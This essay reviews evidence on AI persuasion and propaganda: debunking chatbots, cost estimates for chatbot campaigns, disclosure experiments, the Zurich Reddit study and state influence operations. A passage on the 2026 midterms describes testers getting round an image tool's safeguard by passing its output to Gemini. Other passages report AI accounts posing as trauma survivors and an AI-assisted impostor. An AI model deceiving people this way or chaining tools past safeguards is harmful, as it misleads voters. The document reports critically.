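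The first strong evidence against this came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 conspiracy believers explained their theory to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect persisted two months later. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's checked claims true and none false.

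To find out why it worked, the same three researchers then removed features of the conversation one at a time in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants' average confidence in their theory was about 81 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
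| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, though the groups were so small that the researchers could have missed differences of less than about 6 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a conversation. Debunking may therefore not need a ten-minute discussion, which would make it much easier to deliver.

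Belief fell even in the fifth of participants with the strongest convictions, and it fell by 8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to how they understand the world. These people responded to evidence, so the claim that motivated consumers of misinformation can't be reached is too strong. But most of them remained believers. In the second experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23 percent of those who leaned towards believing their theory ended leaning against it.

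Debunking is harder when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. An AI lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with a conversation about something else. That is roughly half the effect in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. A plain list of the known facts lowered belief by only about a point. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how much was still uncertain.

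This is the kind of data void that breaking news creates, and it may favour falsehood, because someone inventing a story doesn't have to wait for facts as an honest debunker does. Neither experiment had an AI promote the conspiracy theories, so the size of that advantage is unknown. Evidence is mixed on whether debunking theories about one event protects people during the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had received the debunking were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But debunking theories about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

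Another option is to prepare people for a rumour before they hear it. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Reading an article adapted from Breitbart raised confidence in a false rumour about the election by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale. People who had first read a short AI-written article about the rumour became slightly less confident in it. The protection had weakened a week later.

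### What is left of the demand-side argument

The debunking results are a problem for the demand-side view. If believers change their minds when someone answers their own reasons with evidence, then they kept believing partly because good answers were scarce. Few people know enough about the collapse of a particular building on 9/11 to argue with someone who has read about it for years. An LLM can provide those answers, so in this case cheaper persuasive content helps fill a real shortage.

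A defender of the view can reply that the participants had agreed to a study and were paid for it. Someone who closes every fact-check after the first line may never sign up, or may leave when the AI starts to disagree. Anyone can now use the researchers' debunking chatbot, as Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* explains, but a believer has to want to. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from saying that good arguments have no effect on committed believers to saying that good arguments rarely reach them.

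The results on promoting falsehoods concern different people. The researchers accepted only undecided people, who were open to persuasion, and the browsing and Twitter records suggest that most such people seldom see much misinformation. The 13.6-point effect therefore indicates how much an AI could influence them if it got their attention, and can't be applied to the public as a whole.

Undecided people do hear about conspiracy theories, however. Within a week of the first attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard a claim that it was staged, according to a survey cited by Costello, Rabb and colleagues. Only 11 percent believed it. This gap supports the view that people aren't gullible, at least about rumours they hear in passing. But hardly any of the respondents had spent ten minutes with an AI that argued for the rumour and answered each of their doubts.

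## Can a persuader get people to listen, and at what cost?

An AI can answer someone's doubts about a rumour only if that person starts talking to it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message, which means coming across it and paying enough attention to take it in. They must then accept it. The share of a population that a message persuades is therefore:

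share persuaded = share who receive it × share of those who accept it

The experiments on AI conversations mostly paid people to receive the message, so nearly all of them did. In Zaller's model, people who follow politics closely receive most political messages, but they have firm opinions and reject many of the messages they disagree with. People who pay little attention have weaker opinions but receive few messages. The people a chatbot could influence most may therefore be the least likely to start a conversation about politics.

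LLMs make it much cheaper to write a message, but not to show it to people. Getting people's attention may even become more expensive if more campaigns compete for it.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

AI persuasion doesn't have to be very effective to beat ordinary campaigning. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero.

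They found effects in only two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. These results concern candidates in general elections, where most voters already have a party to guide them. A campaign might persuade more people on an unfamiliar policy.

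Showing people more advertisements doesn't seem to help persuaders much. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an eight-month online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020, which showed its targets about 750 advertisements each. On average, it didn't change their turnout. There were signs that it slightly raised turnout among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and slightly lowered it among people who leaned towards Trump. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the same election. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. They removed both sides' advertisements, so opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the result gives little reason to fear more advertising of the same kind.

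### What one persuaded person costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both steps. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 Americans to measure how persuasive a chatbot was once people were talking to it.

In the first study, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others discussed the policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both the video and the chatbot raised support by about 16 percentage points at first, and 7 points of that increase remained five weeks later. Claude was about equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso.

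The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The chatbot did slightly better on immigration and the minimum wage, and the advertisement did better on transgender people's use of restrooms. Overall, the two did not differ in the share of people they persuaded to support the position.

The researchers then tried to recruit listeners outside an experiment by spending $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. If 5 percent of those people changed their minds permanently, the campaign would have persuaded fewer than three people.

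A second set of advertisements offered a $1 gift card and produced 102 conversations for $264.35. But 59 percent of the people who opened the chat wrote nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument. The third method recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

To compare these methods with advertising, the researchers divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person:

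| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid recruits from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid recruits from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruits from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The paper calls these costs per vote, but the effect is on support for an immigration policy. Someone can change their mind about college tuition and still vote for the same party.

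Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the rest of the money went to finding and paying people, so a free AI would make persuasion only about 2 percent cheaper. This is strong evidence for the demand-side view that production costs are not what limits persuaders, at least for chatbots that have to recruit their audience.

However, AI has greatly reduced the cost of holding the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary crowd workers £12 an hour to persuade people. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages, about what it cost to recruit a listener. AI removes nearly all of the wage cost but doesn't reduce the recruitment cost. A campaign that already wanted to hold conversations might therefore save about half its money, but further drops in the price of AI would save it little more.

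### How much depends on the assumptions

The $100 figure for advertising depends on a very cautious assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an experimental effect would remain if the same video ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent and the range was 1 to 60 percent, but they used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They also used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign practitioners had reported for the 2024 election, rather than the $2.70 to $8.10 suggested by Google's data. Yet they assumed the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its experimental effect.

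Changing these inputs one at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement at the prices in Google's data | $5–16 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement keeps 14% of its effect | $7 | $48–74 |
| Chatbot keeps half of its effect | $100 | $96–147 |
| Both keep 14% of their effect | $7 | $341–526 |

Pessimism about the advertisement was reasonable, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they predict persuasion. But similar doubts apply to the chatbot, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their transcripts, people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from a Meta advertisement.

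A conversation probably keeps more of its effect than an advertisement does, because someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But the chatbot loses its cost advantage if it keeps less than about half to three quarters of its effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people. AI conversations might therefore be competitive with advertising, but the estimate doesn't show that they are cheaper.

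The researchers also argue that chatbots would be harder to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Meta's audience is much larger. The paid advertisement reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least twice. At the same rate, reaching 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. YouTube estimated that a month-long advertising campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which would mean 21,000 people persuaded.

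On these figures, the Meta campaign would persuade more people than the YouTube campaign, but it would have to reach three times as many. The argument that chatbots are harder to scale depends on doubt that the next 130 million people would respond like the first 8,253. They might not, because the researchers think a university's name on the advertisements may have raised the response rate, and a campaign usually gets its most willing listeners first.

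### Prices and tools in 2026

Newer models seem to be better at the second step. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on immigration. If a conversation's lasting effect rose by half, the cost per persuaded person would fall by a third, to about $32–$49.

But it isn't clear that the chatbots' effect rose by that much. On immigration, their effect was 20.3 points in March 2025 and averaged 20.3 points with the newer models that August, while the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. Perhaps the second group of participants was harder to persuade, in which case these figures understate how persuasive the newer models were. A different video could also explain the drop.

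Persuaders can also reach people by text message. Texts don't have to compete for a place in a social media feed, and an AI can take over as soon as someone replies. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting a liberal judge texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, inviting them to ask a virtual assistant questions. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 in 100.

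*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) gives a similar figure from Vector Political, a company that sells the technology. The company said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 10 to 20 percent of people who respond exchange ten or more texts, and that a few talk for hours.

Suppose each text costs 3 cents. At the Wisconsin response rate, a conversation would cost about $3.30, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found on Meta. Texting would therefore not change their estimate much unless it brought in people who were easier to persuade.

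Cheap texting may also lead campaigns to send so many messages that people stop responding. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. An Ohio voter described getting up to five a day and feeling "super, super annoyed". If AI makes texting worthwhile for more campaigns, each may get fewer replies.

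### A weak message and a strong conversation

These numbers fit a more general pattern. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

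Conversations with AI could be an exception. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation had 100 times the lasting effect of an advertisement, but most of that difference comes from their assumptions about the real world. In their experiments, where everyone had to pay attention, the two were about equally persuasive.

The following example uses invented numbers close to theirs. A campaign can show a weak message to a million people or hold 20,000 conversations:

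| Illustrative case | People reached | Lasting effect (points) | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak message | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Strong conversation | 20,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Conversation that keeps half its effect | 20,000 | 2.5 | 500 |
| The same, but half the people already agree | 20,000 | 1.25 | 250 |

The conversation does much better than the weak message in the second row, no better in the third, and worse in the fourth. It also requires reaching more people than the table shows. If 1 person in 100 accepts an invitation to talk, the campaign must invite 2 million people to hold 20,000 conversations. Showing the weak message to those 2 million people would persuade 1,000 of them, as many as the conversations would at full strength.

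Persuasiveness and reach can also depend on each other. Tucker (2016), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, estimated that video advertisements that spread online were on average 10 percent less persuasive for every additional million views. Beyond 3 to 4 million views, this loss outweighed the gain in reach. An advertiser therefore can't assume that the most persuasive video will be the one that people share. The same may be true of propaganda, though Tucker studied commercial products and people may share political videos for other reasons.

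### People who know what the chatbot is doing

Persuaders also face people's dislike of AI campaigning. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a person and others to a chatbot. In both countries, people considered the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

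Yet participants were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI. Average willingness was a little below the middle of the scale for both human and AI campaigners. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded somewhat more favourably to the chatbot than others did, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. But participants only imagined being invited, and their answers suggest far more interest than the 1 in 100 response rate that real campaigns report. The answers are therefore a poor guide to how many people would reply.

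Three other studies tested whether information about a chatbot makes it less persuasive once people are talking to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) compared labeling the content as AI-generated with disclosing more fully what the chatbot was trying to do. Orchinik and Rand (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026) warned people that LLMs can have motives beyond giving accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026) told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

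| What people learned before the conversation | Participants | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| That the chatbot was an AI | 1,500 in the UK | None |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | The same 1,500 | About half |
| That an LLM may be trying to persuade them | 3,208 in the US | 48% |
| That ChatGPT was biased against their party | 2,144 in the US | 28% |

The AI label failed because nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, including those who saw no label, already knew that they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. That rule will probably do little to reduce persuasion in campaign conversations.

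From the fuller disclosure, people learned which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. This disclosure cut the average movement from 12.6 points to 6.3. We can't tell which part reduced it most, and learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide something might make anyone suspicious. If the disclosure also halved the lasting effect, it would double the cost per persuaded person and remove the chatbot's advantage in Chen and colleagues' estimate.

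A covert propagandist would not disclose any of this, so Orchinik and Rand's warning, which doesn't depend on the propagandist's cooperation, is more useful. The warning described LLMs in general, and also saying which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. It didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But participants read it just before the conversation, and someone who saw it in a school lesson two years earlier might not remember it.

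Warnings can also make accurate information less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed a chatbot to argue truthfully against common economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34 percent of people completely abandoned the misconception. With the strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, only 22 percent did. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued back more. A politician who doesn't want supporters to hear a correction could use the same tactic.

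Disclosure may work less well when people have no position to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer shoppers towards sponsored products. The share who chose one was 55.5 percent when shoppers were told about the steering and the products were labelled, compared with about 61 percent otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Shoppers who like a product may not care that someone paid to promote it.

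In all these studies, a substantial part of the effect remained. Half of a 12.6-point effect is about the same as the effect of a single AI-written message in the *Levers* experiments. A persuader has to do more to get the same effect when people resist, but these results don't support the old premise that people are hard to persuade once they are listening.

### When people can leave

People can leave a conversation more freely outside an experiment, so a disclosure might make them leave before the chatbot can persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could test part of this because participants had to complete only two of six possible rounds. Those who had read the full disclosure spent longer in the conversation than those who had seen no disclosure, and wrote slightly more messages (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0).

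These people had still agreed to take a paid survey. Chen and colleagues' Meta advertisements are a better test of whether people will start a conversation, since anyone could scroll past, and almost everyone did. But the researchers didn't measure the opinions of the people they recruited through the ads. They assumed the effect would be the same as in their experiments with paid participants.

A campaign could measure both steps together by inviting a random half of its target voters to chat, then comparing everyone it invited, including those who ignored the message, with everyone it didn't. None of these studies did that, and the effect would be hard to detect. If 10,000 of 1.1 million texted voters replied and the conversations raised support among those 10,000 by 5 points, average support among all 1.1 million would rise by less than 0.05 points. Even a survey of 100,000 people could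 not reliably distinguish that from zero.

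## What happened where AI was used for propaganda and campaigning?

A campaign's effect on average opinion is usually too small to measure, so researchers who study AI in real politics mostly count what people made with it and track how far it spread. They got their first big opportunity in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections. The "tech-enabled Armageddon" that some commentators had warned of did not happen. In *Don't Panic Yet* (July 2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay conclude that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, overshadowed AI.

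Part of their explanation is that ordinary campaigning has a weak effect. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on it in the 2024 American elections, including $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the presidential race. A fake video in someone's feed competes for attention much as an advertisement does, so there was little reason to expect it to work far better. The argument applies less to conversations with an LLM, which campaigns had hardly tried by 2024.

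### The fakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They asked whether the maker had meant to deceive anyone and what similar content would have cost without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political uses from a year of elections around the world. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign materials rather than mislead people. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages.

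Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One video made without AI used actors to falsely accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. In another, an editor cut the word "not", so the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the American election, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made fakes.

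The most famous AI fake of the year was a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the saving was tiny compared with the $6 million fine for the consultant who ordered the call. PolitiFact also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

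The cost estimate is convincing for a single fake, but less so for a thousand. Somebody will always pay $300 to influence a presidential election, but perhaps nobody would pay that much to influence a school board race. Making a separate fake for each of 1,000 local races would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but $1,000 at $1 each.

The count also has limits, which Kapoor and Narayanan mostly acknowledge. It includes only cases that someone noticed, and AI-written text is harder to notice than a fake video. The German Marshall Fund's similar list, which started earlier, has 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both sides already supply as much misinformation as their voters want.

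Honest content can also be effective propaganda. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with AI-made cartoons that made him look likable, and won the presidency. The cartoons made no false claims, but they may have changed how people saw him. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that his campaign could have drawn them cheaply without AI. That is true, but it leaves open whether the cartoons worked.

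*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another partial explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Their fear of these consequences could fade if other campaigns used fakes and got away with it.

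### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with almost the same title, examined a real propaganda site, DCWeekly.org, which adopted AI tools while it was already running. The site was part of a Russian-backed network that the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023. The researchers compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site adopted AI. They found that it had doubled its output, as ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports, and covered a wider range of subjects.

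The researchers then ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the later articles were no less credible or persuasive to readers than the earlier ones.

This is the best evidence so far that AI removes a limit on what a working propaganda outlet can produce. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the site also gained money or staff at about the same time, though that seems unlikely. The survey is weaker evidence of harm, because participants read articles that researchers gave them, and being "as persuasive as before" doesn't mean much if the earlier articles weren't very persuasive.

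Doubling the number of articles also doesn't double the number of readers. If saturation holds, most of the extra articles went unread. They might still have been useful, because a site that covers sport and business every day looks more like a newspaper, and a reader who follows a link to one planted story may trust it more. The study did not measure how much this helped.

### Strangers who had asked for an argument

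Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who weren't being paid and didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its author a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of the results, describes how the accounts worked. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the persuader. The first received only the post. The second also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third was a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post and chose the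 best in a knockout tournament judged by an LLM. The account waited at least ten minutes before posting it, so that the reply wouldn't seem suspiciously fast.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | Share of expert users it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 96.5% |
| AI with personal information | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 75.4% |
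| Ordinary users | 2.7% | – |

The "experts" were frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The gap between the first two versions could easily be due to chance, so personal information made little difference, as in the *Levers* experiments. Training on successful examples didn't help in either study. According to the researchers, no forum user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

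The comparison with people is less reliable than the one among the AI versions, because the researchers randomised only the AI versions. The human rate includes every direct reply to a post, and many of those were probably written quickly by people who didn't much care, so the comparison with experts is more impressive.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, those 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the AI had won no deltas on the deleted posts, its rate would be 6.6 percent (70 out of 1,061), still more than twice the human rate. The deletions therefore probably don't explain the AI's lead.

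The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Their rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had asked the users for consent. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. A university ethics committee had approved the experiment, and a researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so the comments written under these identities must have passed that review. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish the study.

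These invented identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because someone who changes their mind after reading about a stranger's trauma may be responding to the testimony rather than the reasoning. The results therefore show how well an AI persuades when it can lie about who it is. That is the relevant test for covert propaganda, but it doesn't show how well an honest AI would do on the same forum.

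The Zurich experiment makes it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as politeness from paid participants. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so they are about as willing an audience as anyone could find. Recruiting them cost nothing, whereas Chen and colleagues paid at least $2.39 for each conversation. However, the scale was small, with the accounts commenting on only about nine posts a day. A delta also doesn't measure how far someone's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. Other readers may have changed their minds too, but nobody measured that.

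### Borrowing someone else's readers

A propagandist with no audience can also try to reach one by publishing in a real news outlet. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian campaign that did this with seven invented journalists. The company found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized and focused on world affairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The first article appeared in July 2025, and they became more frequent after the US-Iran war began.

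The operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English and asked it to revise them to fit each outlet's submission guidelines, then write an email to the editor. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces how one column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its supposed author was Ervin B. Hoskins, an American freelance writer with accounts on several social networks. The newspaper received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and didn't check whether Hoskins existed.

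As Mina points out, an article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who was behind it. It therefore isn't quite right to call these articles fabricated news stories, as some accounts of the case do. A fact-checker could have verified every sentence and still missed that the author was fake.

OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads beyond where it started. It gave the articles a 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments about the war. These got little engagement and a rating of 2. The mass-produced comments therefore did worse than the articles, which covered much the same subject but had to get past an editor. This isn't a controlled comparison, since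 comments and articles differ in many other ways.

The pace of publication also suggests that the operators were limited by editors' willingness to accept articles rather than by the time needed to write them. They placed almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month, and an LLM can write that many in a few minutes. AI also helped get articles accepted, because fluent prose that followed an outlet's guidelines aroused less suspicion. The operators could have hired a native speaker to edit the drafts, but that person might have asked questions or talked to a reporter.

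An earlier Iranian campaign had less success. It used ChatGPT to write about the American election and other subjects, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that this material had reached a meaningful audience. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI investigated for its October 2026 report, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

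The report's other case was a Russian campaign in Latin America, which used AI even less for writing. Its operators ran a false think tank, whose local employees produced most of the original content and apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email in May 2026 that told them to hold events about Ukraine and mention Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about the email, some with a reaction from a member of the European Parliament.

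OpenAI rated this campaign 5, higher than any other it had disrupted. A forged email and some unwitting employees would have worked just as well before generative AI, so the campaign that spread furthest seems to have depended least on AI-generated text.

Mina also describes a case that is closer to the conversations in the experiments. According to Anthropic, someone gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. They used the results in conversations with people who didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor. None of the persuasion experiments tested this combination of an AI's fluency and trust in a real person. There is no estimate of how many of these people believed the impostor.

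### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the United States had become much less cautious by 2026. Attack advertisements with invented scenes of opponents were widespread by June, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). One fake video targeted the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, and chatbots later repeated it. In November 2026, Nieman Lab reported that Poynter, a journalism institute, had counted $187 million spent on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, so the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000, though it may have missed some AI-generated advertisements.

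By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video advertisements made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose this, and no federal law required them to. But an unlabelled video isn't necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, and a picture of an invented family at breakfast, for example, is unlikely to mislead anyone about a candidate.

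Campaigns spent the $187 million on showing the advertisements to people, not on making them, and AI has not made showing them cheap. If campaigns would otherwise have spent the money on conventional advertisements, voters saw no more political advertising as a result, though what they saw may have been nastier. The sum was also small for American politics, at a little over 1 percent of what the whole 2024 cycle cost.

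It is also unclear whether the advertisements helped. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that growing evidence suggests they can backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI. For example, Andrew Cuomo's AI-made advertisements about Zohran Mamdani drew wide criticism in the 2025 race for mayor of New York. But Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility in 2024. Both could be true if a fake pleases people who already dislike its target and annoys everyone else. It would then mobilise those who already agree with it without persuading others.

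Fakes were easy to make. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, between February and August 2026. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections, even when the testers pressed them. But every tool the testers asked for deceptive images, video or audio made something convincing, such as a picture of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes as AI-made, including some they had generated themselves.

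Some of the safeguards were easy to get around. When the testers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary post. They gave that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. When they repeated the tests in October, ChatGPT had become stricter and produced only cartoons. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

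These tests show what the tools allow, not how many people used them this way or whether any voter believed the results. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a determined person can make a convincing fake without AI for only a few hundred dollars, stricter image generators would mostly stop less determined people. That could still be worthwhile, because teenagers with a grudge against a local official are more common fakers than foreign intelligence services.

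### What a quiet election proves

Nearly all of this evidence concerns output and reach. Researchers can count articles, advertisements and outlets, but to measure a change in belief they need to know what the same voters would have thought without them. The midterms don't provide an easy comparison because about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Comparing races with and without these advertisements would mostly compare places where Republicans chose to spend money with places where they didn't.

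Election results are even less sensitive to small effects. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Chris Taylor, the candidate the texting chatbot supported in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, won by a large margin. Even if the chatbot had changed the votes of one in ten of the roughly 10,000 people it talked to, that would be about 1,000 votes, and she would have won without them. That many votes could decide a very close race, but polls wouldn't detect them in either case.

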